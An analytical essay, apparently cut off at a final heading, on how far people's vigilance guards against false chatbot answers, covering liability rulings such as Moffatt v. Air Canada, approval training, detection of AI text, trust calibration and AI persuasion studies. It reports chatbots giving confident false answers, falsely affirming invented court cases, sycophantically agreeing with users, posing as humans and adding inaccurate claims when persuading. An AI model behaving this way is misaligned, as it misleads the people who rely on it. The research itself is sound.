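Most safeguards on human speech apply to a chatbot only through the company that runs it. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is a good example. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It wrongly answered that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The page it linked to ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, applied for the reduction and didn't get it.

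A vigilant listener would have had little reason to doubt the answer, because it was plausible, it appeared on the airline's own website, and the chatbot had nothing to gain. (Air Canada never explained how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model.) The table compares what each safeguard relies on for a human speaker and for a chatbot.

| Safeguard | Human speaker | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
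| Cues to competence | It is hard to sound like an expert without knowing something | True and false answers sound equally expert |
| Judging motive | The listener asks what the speaker stands to gain | The program has no stake, but the company does |
| Track record | Past accuracy is some guide to the next answer | Accuracy varies with topic, wording and version |
| Reputation | The speaker loses partners and customers | The company loses customers |
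| Commitment | The speaker answers for the claim | The company may, if a court holds it to the claim |
| Checking the content | The listener uses what she already knows | The same, but people often ask about things they don't know |

### Sounding like an expert

The philosopher P. D. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, describes five ways of deciding whether to believe something one reads online, and argues that chatbots undermine all of them to some degree. One is to consider its style. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, although a few people learn only the jargon. A language model learns to produce text that resembles existing text, so it can write like a physicist whether or not the physics is right.

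Lying fluently was easy long before chatbots, so fluent speech never showed that a speaker was honest. A long, well-organised explanation of a technical subject was decent evidence of competence, because it is hard to give one without understanding the subject, but chatbots have weakened that evidence.

Hedging is another cue to competence, since a good doctor will admit when a question is outside her field. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67 per cent of the time, hedged 7.5 per cent of its answers and never declined to answer. Even if every hedged answer had been wrong, nearly nine in ten of the wrong answers would have come without a warning. Companies have since replaced those models. But when Ulmer and colleagues analysed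 five commercial models, they found that words such as "certainly" and "possibly" sometimes matched the accuracy of the answers perfectly and sometimes indicated the opposite, so a user who doesn't know which is happening can't learn much from them.

### Testing what a chatbot knows

People also test a source on the part of a subject they already know, and trust it on the rest if it does well. This is sensible with a human expert, because her knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where theirs does. Magnus tried it on ChatGPT with the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an idea that only a handful of papers mention by that name. When he asked about the thesis directly, ChatGPT said it had no information. But when he first asked about inductive risk, a better-known related topic, it gave a fairly good answer and then wrote several paragraphs about the thesis, many of them wrong. In one exchange it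 said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis.

Asking the same chatbot twice doesn't help much either. In 2023 a lawyer who had gotten court cases from ChatGPT asked it whether they were real. It said it had found them in legal databases, which it couldn't access. The cases didn't exist, and a judge fined him and a colleague. As with acquaintances who all heard a story from the same angry customer, the second answer wasn't independent of the first.

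A chatbot's track record may also belong to a version that no longer exists. Companies change their models often, and when a model stops giving a notorious wrong answer, users can't tell whether it has improved in general or someone has only patched that answer.

Some of Magnus's argument has dated, since his example comes from a 2023 model that couldn't look anything up. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, now link to web pages that a user can read for herself. His most sweeping claim, that chatbots can produce only "bullshit" because they model discourse and not the world, is also too strong. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth, but a thermometer is indifferent to the truth and still reliable, and Magnus himself believes a shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock. A user needs to know how often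 the answers are right and which ones are. Magnus's argument is stronger on this point, because accuracy varies so much with the topic and the wording that she can't learn either from a single figure.

Checking the content works whether a person or an AI produced it. The user can run code, follow a link or judge whether an argument holds up, and the name of the thesis is enough to show that the answer mentioning Popper and Lewis is wrong. She can also question a chatbot closely without the risk of offending it, as she might offend a friend. But Ulmer and colleagues point out that people increasingly use chatbots to find information, so they often lack the knowledge to judge whether an answer is plausible.

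### Help from a speaker with nothing to gain

A chatbot lacks many of the motives behind human lies, such as earning a commission or hiding an affair. But the company that runs it wants people to keep using the product, and an airline that runs one also wants to sell flights. In the experiment with the chocolate-milk lobbyist, people checked the figures more carefully when the speaker's motive was obvious, but a friendly answer from a chatbot does little to remind people of the company's motives.

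Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, hypothesizes that fluent, helpful AI systems may get past people's vigilance without deceiving anyone, because they give people few reasons for doubt. He calls a system's fluency, helpfulness and lack of self-interest "honest non-signals". The system really has these qualities, but they don't indicate what they would in a person, such as understanding or goodwill. People discount an advertiser's boasts because they know that boasting is easy and that the advertiser wants their money. But an AI's answer to a user's exact question looks as if it took effort, and nobody visibly profits from it.

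Maynard suggests four ways this could happen. Text that is easy to read feels truer. Warmth combined with apparent competence suggests a trustworthy expert. Users may let a chatbot judge for them by asking it whether an argument is good or a source is reliable. Training may also teach a model to agree with its users.

He also speculates that sophisticated users may be more exposed. They use chatbots more, and they may check less because they are confident of noticing mistakes. They may also watch for the wrong mistakes. A programmer might catch an invented function name but miss how the chatbot has led him to frame the problem. People who build a chatbot into their daily work may start treating its answers as their own. Clever people are also good at finding reasons for what they already believe. Dan Kahan and colleagues found that more numerate people were more politically polarised, apparently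 because they used their skill to defend their own side.

Maynard says nobody has tested the hypothesis directly, and he calls the part about sophisticated users speculation. The related evidence is thin. In a study of 666 people, those who used AI more often were less disposed to think critically, but less critical people may be more drawn to AI. Maynard also expects expertise, high stakes and clear feedback about errors to protect users. Sophisticated users probably have more expertise and feedback than most, so the prediction about them could easily be wrong.

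The hypothesis is most plausible for subjects the user has no firm beliefs about. Coherence checking doesn't depend on suspecting the speaker, so an answer that contradicts something she is sure of should still make her hesitate. People can also learn new habits of suspicion, as they did with advertising over the twentieth century, but they will learn slowly if they seldom find out that a chatbot was wrong.

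### Training on approval

Chatbots may give agreeable answers because developers train them on people's approval. In a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second program to predict the raters' choices, then adjust the chatbot to give answers that this program scores highly. Raters can favour an answer for being true only when they can tell that it is.

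To see how this can favour guessing, suppose that a model can either guess confidently or admit that it doesn't know, and that a rater prefers the guess unless she notices that it is false. If the guess is right with probability *p*, and she notices a false one with probability *d*, then the guess wins with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)*d*.

Suppose raters compare a model's guess with an admission of ignorance, and prefer the guess unless they notice it is false. If the model is right 30 per cent of the time and raters notice 40 per cent of false answers, they will prefer the guess in 72 per cent of comparisons. If raters notice fewer than half of the false answers, they will prefer the guess in most comparisons even when every guess is wrong. If they noticed all of them, they would prefer the guess in most comparisons only when the model was right more than half the time.

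Training on human ratings discourages the falsehoods that raters catch and can encourage the ones they miss. A human liar has to work out what listeners will believe, whereas raters' mistakes shape what an AI says before it has any users.

The best evidence that people sometimes approve of false answers is a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which Maynard describes. They found that models trained on human approval were sycophantic, meaning that they fitted their answers to users' beliefs even when the beliefs were wrong. Human raters, and the programs that predict raters' choices, preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one "a non-trivial fraction of the time", though they may still have preferred the correct answer most of the time.

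*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a preprint with no new experiments, goes further and claims that such training gives truth no weight at all. This is probably an exaggeration, because raters who catch even some falsehoods give truth some weight. But DeVilling makes a useful point about calibration. Suppose a model is 70 per cent sure of each of 100 answers and gets 70 right. Its internal estimates are perfectly calibrated, but if it states every answer as plain fact, the user has no idea that 30 are wrong. Developers could have raters reward answers that sound only as sure as they should. DeVilling cites earlier work in which rewarding "I don't know" made models more truthful but seem less helpful, so companies that do this may have to accept less satisfied users.

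### Who is asserting?

In an example from the Prindle Institute (2026), a friend who tells you something false owes you an apology and can't excuse himself by saying that anyone can be wrong. It is less clear who owes an apology for a chatbot's false answer, because philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether anyone has asserted it.

One view is that a model that tells a user "Your package arrives Tuesday" has made an assertion. DeVilling judges the sentence by what it does. It works as a claim to know, and the user relies on it, whatever is happening inside the model. The sentence can therefore be criticised as unjustified. But the commitment account requires a speaker who can be held to the claim, and the model has nothing to lose by being wrong.

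Magnus thinks that when a chatbot produces a sentence, nobody has asserted it. The chatbot has no beliefs in the usual sense, so it can't be sincere, and no human wrote the sentence. He mentions Fintan Mallory's proposal that users engage in a kind of make-believe, reading the text as if someone meant it. Mallory accepts that his account doesn't tell users whether to believe what they read. Magnus also mentions "quasi-testimony", Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller's term for the output of such systems.

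The remaining possibility is that the company asserts it through the chatbot, even though nobody at the company knew about the sentence or meant it. A company can take responsibility for sentences that none of its staff has read by offering the system to the public under its own name. The law can also impose that responsibility without deciding whether anyone made an assertion in the philosophical sense.

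### What courts have decided

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot, told customers. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no duty to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay the customer, Moffatt, $812.02.

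A German appeal court in Hamm reached a similar result on 12 May 2026. A chatbot on a beauty clinic's website had allegedly misrepresented the clinic's doctors, and according to the law firm Härting, the court treated the chatbot's answers as the clinic's own conduct. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) takes the two cases as signs that judges will hold chatbots to the same standards as ordinary web pages. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the Hamm ruling isn't final, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

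Two weeks later a Munich court applied the idea to a search engine, in LG München I (2026). Google's AI Overviews had linked two publishing companies to scams, apparently by mixing them up with other firms. One overview began with "Yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. None of the pages it linked to connected the publishers with those firms. The court held that the overviews were Google's own statements, since Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence its algorithms. It also reasoned that if Google were not responsible, the publishers might have no one to take action against, because the people who wrote the linked pages had never made the claims.

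*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes German courts as converging on this view, and adds 2025 rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg. But on 1 June 2026 a Berlin court declined to treat AI summaries as the search engine's own statements. According to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (Grünecker, 2026), the judges thought users understand them as summaries of other people's websites. That case was about trademarks and unfair competition rather than damage to a reputation, so the two rulings can both stand for now.

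American courts have been more cautious. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued its developer, OpenAI. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies* reports that the judge held that a reasonable reader wouldn't take the answer as a statement of fact, given OpenAI's warnings about mistakes, and that the company hadn't been negligent.

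Other American cases may go differently. US law protects websites from liability for what other people post, but The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) argues that this protection wouldn't cover text that a company's own program composes. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google failed to get a suit dismissed over its AI's false statements about the activist Robby Starbuck. The ruling only allows the case to go ahead.

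In China, a chatbot invented a university campus, insisted it existed when the user objected, and promised him compensation. Li (2026), in *Can you sue AI for lying?*, reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court classed AI output as a service rather than a product with independent liability, and concludes that the answer is no.

The Georgia and Munich courts disagreed most directly about warnings. A general warning hedges every answer, so it protects the company without telling the user which answers are doubtful. Google argued in Munich that users know they shouldn't blindly trust AI. The court replied that a false statement isn't usually excused because people can look it up, and that the overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. By the court's reasoning, Google wanted the protection of a hedge while still offering the overviews as answers people could rely on.

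### What a company loses when the answer is wrong

The deterrence condition, *G* < *xV*, holds when the gain from a lie (*G*) is less than the chance of exposure (*x*) times the loss if exposed (*V*). A chatbot gains nothing from a false answer and loses nothing when a user catches it, so the condition has to apply to the company. Companies decide how much to spend on preventing false answers and seldom decide to have a chatbot tell a particular lie, so *G* is whatever a company saves or earns by not preventing false answers.

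The tribunal found that Moffatt had overpaid by $650.88 and ordered the airline to repay that with $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of $812.02. If the overpayment was the airline's gain and the order was its only loss, the airline would profit from such false answers unless *x*, the share of misled passengers who pursued their claims and won, exceeded 650.88/812.02, or about 80 per cent. Few people would go through months of emails and then a tribunal for that sum. Bad publicity and lost customers probably worry an airline more than the award does.

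A single mistake matters little to a company with many users, but the same mistake can recur very often. Suppose that each subscriber to a chatbot is worth $100 in future profit, that users notice one false answer in 20, and that one in 50 of those who notice cancels. A false answer then costs the company 0.05 × 0.02 × $100, or 10 cents. If a million subscribers get the same false answer, the company loses $100,000, and it may be able to correct the answer for all of them at once. Reputation could therefore work better on the company than it does on human speakers, who have to be corrected one by one. But if users notice only one false answer in 2,000, the same mistake costs $1,000, and the company may not bother to correct it.

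A company that depends on repeat customers has good reason to remove mistakes that are common and easy to notice, and much less reason to remove others. Maynard thinks many errors may go undetected but gives no rate. The rate must depend heavily on what users do with the answers. Code that calls a non-existent library fails as soon as the user runs it. Moffatt discovered the error when he asked for the refund, and he had a screenshot of the answer, so there was no dispute about who had claimed what. Someone who asks about the causes of a war may never do anything that would reveal a mistake.

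Users are even less likely to notice a false answer about somebody else. A shopper who reads that a publisher runs scams will probably buy her books elsewhere and never learn that the claim was false. In the Munich case the publishers found the overviews themselves, and their lawyers complained to Google on 2 February 2026. By the publishers' account, a search on 10 February still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google wrote to ask for more information. The injunction from LG München I allows fines of up to €250,000 for each violation but covers only the false claims the publishers had already found.

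## Does people's trust in AI answers follow how reliable they are?

Someone who knows a chatbot wrote an answer can at least ask how often chatbots are wrong. But AI text also appears unlabelled in emails, reviews and dating profiles, and most readers are poor at recognising it.

### Can people tell that an AI is speaking?

In a Turing test, a judge has to work out which of two conversation partners is a machine. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants talked with a person and a program at once for five minutes. They took GPT-4.5 for the person 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, and Meta's Llama 3.1 56 per cent of the time with the same instruction. The rate for GPT-4o, one of the baselines, was 21 per cent, about the same as for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. Most commercial chatbots don't pretend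 to be people, but anyone can instruct one to.

People also find newer models' writing harder to recognise as AI-generated. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) gave 3,824 people short stories about topics such as irony and deception. Each story came with one response by a person and one by a model, and participants had to identify either the AI's or the person's. On a scale where 0 means guessing, they scored 1.36 at finding GPT-4's response and 1.10 at finding the person's. With GPT-5, the scores fell to 0.77 and 0.27. A score of 0.27 means being right roughly 55 to 58 per cent of the time, depending on the conversion method.

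GPT-5's text still differed from the human text, but participants made little use of the differences. A statistical model using features such as punctuation, typing errors and repetition told the two apart 92.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 scored about 2 when it did the participants' task. Participants who often used chatbots were better at identifying GPT-5's responses, but no better at identifying the human ones.

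An older set of experiments suggests why people miss the clues. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, showed 4,600 participants self-descriptions of the kind people post on dating, job and holiday-letting sites. In the three main experiments, participants correctly judged whether a person or an AI had written the text 50 to 52 per cent of the time, and neither payment nor feedback helped much. They agreed with one another more than chance would predict because they shared the same wrong ideas. They took grammatical mistakes and long words as signs of AI, though both were more common in the human texts, and thought mentions of family suggested a human writer, though these were no guide. They could have reached about 59 per cent by flagging whatever seemed nonsensical or repetitive as AI.

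This shared mistake about AI text resembles the belief that liars look away, but it is easier to exploit. Jakesch and colleagues trained a program on participants' guesses and used it to select AI texts that people would think were written by humans. New participants judged 65.7 per cent of these texts to be human, compared with 51.7 per cent of the texts that people had written.

Professional readers do only slightly better. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57 per cent of AI texts and 64 per cent of human ones. In *Confidence without consensus?*, clinicians correctly identified 49 per cent of AI-written urology abstracts and 62 per cent of human-written ones. Practice may help more than professional knowledge. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites evidence that people who write with language models daily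 recognise AI non-fiction with high accuracy, whereas training courses raise accuracy only to about 55 per cent.

Some of the evidence is less informative. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts for *Can Humans Tell?* and concluded that people can't tell human writing from machine writing. But about 98 per cent of the texts came from machines, so participants probably made only about 50 judgements of human writing.

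Readers who can't recognise AI text may also suspect people unfairly. In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, Japanese participants could answer "AI", "human" or neither, and only 31.5 per cent correctly attributed the human texts to a human. So a person who writes her own job application can't count on readers to believe she did.

### Three ways trust can go wrong

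Chatbot users already know they are talking to an AI, but that doesn't tell them whether an answer is right or how far to believe it. They can trust the chatbot too much, trust it too little, or trust its right and wrong answers equally. They can make the last mistake even if their overall trust matches how often the chatbot is right.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The table shows how confident four imaginary users are in its answers.

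| User | Confidence when it is right | Confidence when it is wrong | Average confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 90% | 90% | Trusts it too much, and can't tell which answers are wrong |
| Ben | 70% | 70% | 70% | Trusts it the right amount overall, but can't tell which answers are wrong |
| Carla | 60% | 20% | 48% | Trusts it too little, but can tell good answers from bad |
| Dev | 85% | 35% | 70% | Trusts it the right amount, and can tell good answers from bad |

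Ben knows that 30 answers are wrong, but he doesn't know which ones to check. Carla is too suspicious, yet if she has time to check 30 answers, she will choose them better than he does. Researchers can't distinguish Ben from Dev with surveys of how much people trust AI. They need to record people's confidence in each answer and compare it with whether the answer was right.

### What people's confidence follows

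In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans 40 questions each, with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

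The researchers also measured the models' own confidence, which users don't normally see. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. For a multiple-choice question, they used the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true".

They then measured how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is how often a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

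| Model | Answers that were right | Score for the model's own confidence | Score for participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities held a good deal of information about which answers were right, but the explanations conveyed very little of this information. Participants who thought they knew a subject well did not do significantly better.

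On the multiple-choice questions, participants also trusted the models too much. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, the gap between their confidence and the model's accuracy averaged about 29 percentage points. The choice of questions may explain part of this gap, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. Someone used to a chatbot that does well on everyday questions would naturally overrate it here. The choice of questions can't so easily explain why participants failed to tell right answers from wrong ones, since the models' own confidence separated them much better on the same questions.

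In a further experiment, each answer came with one of the phrases "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Participants believed the unsure answers less. They believed answers more when the explanation was longer, but the extra words didn't help them judge the answers. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

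Few of Steyvers's participants knew enough to find the flaw in an explanation of an exam question, and a model can write a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. Without the knowledge to check an explanation, participants seem to have treated its length as a sign of quality. This seems to conflict with the idea that listeners can recognise a good argument. But when students solved the selection task in groups, those who saw the answer could show the others why it was right because the others had everything they needed to follow the argument.

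### Would it help if chatbots admitted doubt?

If people respond sensibly to "I am not sure", chatbots could say it when their internal confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect by reanalyzing only those cases in their results where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, for all three models, participants' confidence was closer to the answers' actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

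This was a reanalysis, so no participant used a chatbot that consistently hedged in the right places. The benefit might be larger for people who had learned that its hedges were informative. But the hedging didn't make participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions any more accurate. In 82 per cent of cases they had given the model's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. Accurate hedges help mainly people who can look the answer up or ask someone else.

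The source of the hedge also matters. The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is, but its answer can be a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, models answered factual questions whose answers nobody could look up. Most of the models were overconfident, and their reported confidence, like people's, was close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, ChatGPT-5 was one of the most accurate models, but the correlation between its reported confidence and its accuracy was −0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. Steyvers and colleagues used different models and questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable with these. Still, hedges based on such reports would give users little help.

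### Sources that nobody opens

Many chatbots now link to sources, so users can check the source instead of judging the answer. This should solve part of the problem, but only if users open the links. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global survey in which 66 per cent of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

A citation can make a wrong answer look well supported if the reader doesn't open the source. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park cite a 2025 experiment by Ding and colleagues in which even irrelevant citations raised people's trust. They add that about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations fail to support the answer, and that people who open one of these sources trust the answer much less.

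Sohn and colleagues then tested whether a hedge would make people check an answer's source. Participants answered obscure quiz questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Some of its answers began with "I'm not sure", and every answer linked to either a relevant page or an unrelated one. Participants opened the source 30 per cent of the time without the hedge and 70 per cent with it. After opening a source, they accepted the answer in 58 per cent of cases if the page was relevant and 16 per cent if it wasn't.

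A few words more than doubled the rate of checking, but the experiment was a pilot with only six participants. Its figures imply that when participants didn't open the source, they accepted nearly every answer with an irrelevant link but only about 62 per cent of those with a relevant one. This is odd, because people who hadn't looked should have treated the two much alike. The published figures also don't separate right answers from wrong ones, so participants who rejected an answer with an irrelevant link may sometimes have rejected a correct one.

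### A chatbot or a scientist?

People who find it hard to judge an answer may judge its source instead. Two German experiments tested how people judge a chatbot as a source of health advice. In October 2023, 508 adults read a conversation in which a chatbot called ChatAI gave correct information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some also read a warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be of poor quality.

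The warning had no detectable effect on how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. More than half failed a check on whether they had taken in what they read about its data, but excluding them didn't change the result. Ignoring the warning did no harm here because the information was true. Still, the result suggests that the general warnings companies attach to their chatbots do little to change what people believe, even if they help the company in court, as in the Georgia libel case.

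In February 2024 the same team showed 1,059 other Germans the text, attributed to either ChatAI or a human scientist. On seven-point scales, participants rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 and the chatbot's at 5.11, a difference of about half a standard deviation. They also rated the scientist's information as more credible, at 5.38 compared with 4.96. Because the sentences were true and identical in both cases, the chatbot's lower credibility rating is a mild case of too little trust. Trusting the scientist more as a source is reasonable, since she has training and a reputation to lose.

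Participants also found the text more objective when it appeared bit by bit, as in a live chat, than when it appeared all at once. The same happened with both the scientist and the chatbot, though how text is displayed doesn't affect whether it is true. The experiments can't show whether trust follows accuracy, because all the information was accurate and no participants talked to the chatbot themselves.

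Some people turn to AI because they distrust human advisers. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) gave 55 Colombian students 30 situations, such as wanting revenge on someone or needing to know the year the light bulb was invented, and asked whether they would consult an AI, a voice assistant, a friend of their own age, an adult or a priest. The students chose the adult 35 per cent of the time and the AI 28 per cent of the time, using the AI mostly for factual questions. Those who trusted people less tended to choose the AI more often.

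The title overstates what this study can show. The students had to pick one adviser, so anyone who avoided the humans was bound to pick a machine more often. The study also didn't measure whether any adviser was right. A student who asks an AI for the date of an invention may be choosing sensibly, whether or not she trusts priests. But if distrust of people does push some users towards chatbots, their trust in chatbots will depend partly on something unrelated to chatbots' accuracy.

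### When people do notice bad answers

People's trust varied more with accuracy in a Polish experiment. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, had 99 students each read one of three GPT-4 dialogues about exercise and mental health. One was accurate, another claimed that exercise "detoxifies the brain" and can replace psychotherapy for clinical depression, and the third claimed that electromagnetic fields from muscles realign neural pathways. On a seven-point scale, students rated the accurate dialogue's credibility at 5.30, the detox one at 3.73 and the electromagnetic one at 3.36.

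The Polish students could probably do this because the false claims clashed with what they already knew about the body. Steyvers's participants had no such knowledge for most of the exam questions. Together, these results fit the coherence-checking account, in which people catch falsehoods that conflict with their beliefs but can detect almost no others. Even so, the students didn't rate the wildest dialogue significantly lower than the merely dubious one, and they were about equally willing to share all three.

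Rządeczka and colleagues mainly studied intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own beliefs may be wrong. Students who scored higher on it gave the false dialogues lower ratings, with correlations of −0.39 and −0.46. For the accurate dialogue, the correlation was only −0.04. The researchers conclude that humility makes people more skeptical of falsehoods without making them doubt everything. But with 33 students in each group, the correlations are too imprecise to show that they really differ.

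About 62 per cent of the students correctly said that an AI had taken part in the dialogue, and humbler students were no better at this. So skill at judging the content wasn't associated with skill at identifying the source.

### Answers that agree with the user

A chatbot that agrees with its users gives them another poor reason to trust it. Training on people's approval can make a chatbot sycophantic, and earlier research on visible reasoning suggests that users reward this. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) report in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* that when people could read a model's reasoning, their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with its answer rather than how good the reasoning was.

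Another party's agreement is evidence that an answer is right only if that party might have disagreed. Suppose a woman answers yes-or-no questions and is right 60 per cent of the time. She then consults a chatbot that is right 80 per cent of the time and makes its mistakes independently of hers. They are both right in 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 per cent of cases and both wrong in 0.4 × 0.2 = 8 per cent. When they agree, she is therefore right in 48/56, or about 86 per cent, of cases.

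If the chatbot just repeats what she thinks, its agreement is no evidence that she is right, and her chance of being right is still 60 per cent. But its reply may look the same as an independent chatbot's. If she mistakes it for one, she will be 86 per cent sure of answers that are right 60 per cent of the time, and she will trust it most when it confirms her own mistakes.

One remedy is to show users what is happening inside the model. Karny and colleagues measured six traits, including sycophancy, in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 and displayed them in a diagram beside the chat. In an experiment with 246 people, those who saw the diagram predicted and judged the chatbot's behaviour better and were less overconfident about their predictions. A diagram that changed during the conversation worked better than a fixed one. The improvements were modest, and the experiment didn't test whether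 people could tell if the chatbot's answers were true. Still, a user who can see that sycophancy is high would have a reason to discount the chatbot's praise.

### Do users learn from its mistakes?

Many users say that mistakes haven't changed their trust. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025, using ChatGPT as their example. About two thirds said they had come across hallucinations, which are false but plausible statements by a model. When asked how this had affected their trust, 49 per cent reported no change, 20 per cent a slight fall and 31 per cent a large one.

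Participants whose trust didn't change hadn't necessarily failed to learn, since some had been sceptical from the start. About one in nine described adjusting their trust to the situation, which is closer to good judgement. One said they would trust the information completely if a mistake didn't matter, but only 70 or 80 per cent if it had to be right. Higher stakes are a reason to check an answer more carefully, but they don't change the chance that it is right.

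Survey respondents answered only once and from memory. Some apparently lost trust during the survey, after seeing an example of a hallucination. In the German sunscreen experiments, more frequent chatbot users found chatbots more trustworthy, but this too has at least two explanations. They may have learned that chatbots are usually right, or people who trust chatbots may use them more. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by following the same users for months and checking whether their trust falls on topics where the chatbot has misled them.

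The best-supported of the three problems is that people's trust in AI answers varies too little with accuracy, at least when they lack the knowledge to check an answer. The main evidence is a 2024 study of GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. It also found that people trusted answers to difficult exam questions too much, while the German results from 2023 and 2024 show that people trusted correct health information slightly too little. Newer models are more accurate, so a level of trust that was too high for GPT-3.5 may be about right for them.

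Greater accuracy won't necessarily help people spot the remaining mistakes, and it gives them less practice at spotting them. Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten questions a day and notices one in 20 of its false answers. If 30 per cent of its answers are false, she will catch a mistake about once a week. If only 5 per cent are false, she will catch one about every 40 days, although it still gives her a false answer every other day.

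## Does vigilance hold when an AI sets out to persuade?

A chatbot that answers exam questions has no particular conclusion to promote. Once someone instructs it to change a person's mind, it has a goal, and two kinds of vigilance should affect how well it succeeds. Source vigilance should rise, as it did when a lobbyist praised his own industry's chocolate milk. Content vigilance should lead people to accept good arguments and reject bad ones. If both work, a persuasive AI should do better when it argues for the truth, and worse when listeners know it is trying to persuade them.

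### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trials so far. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK rated how far they agreed with political statements, discussed one with a language model for an average of nine minutes, and rated them again. Across the trials, 19 models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues. The most persuasive model in ordinary use, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no such conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was also 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from it.

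The researchers gave the models one of eight strategies at random. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as reframing the issue around the listener's moral values, did worse than that second instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point. Each extra checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

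People responded to reasons more than to technique, which seems encouraging for content vigilance, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI with web access check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81 per cent of them accurate. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other strategies. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30 per cent) would be inaccurate. The average condition produced fewer than six claims per conversation, of which about one (16 per cent) was inaccurate.

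The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model that has to produce many claims runs short of good ones and includes false ones.

### Debating champions and canvassers

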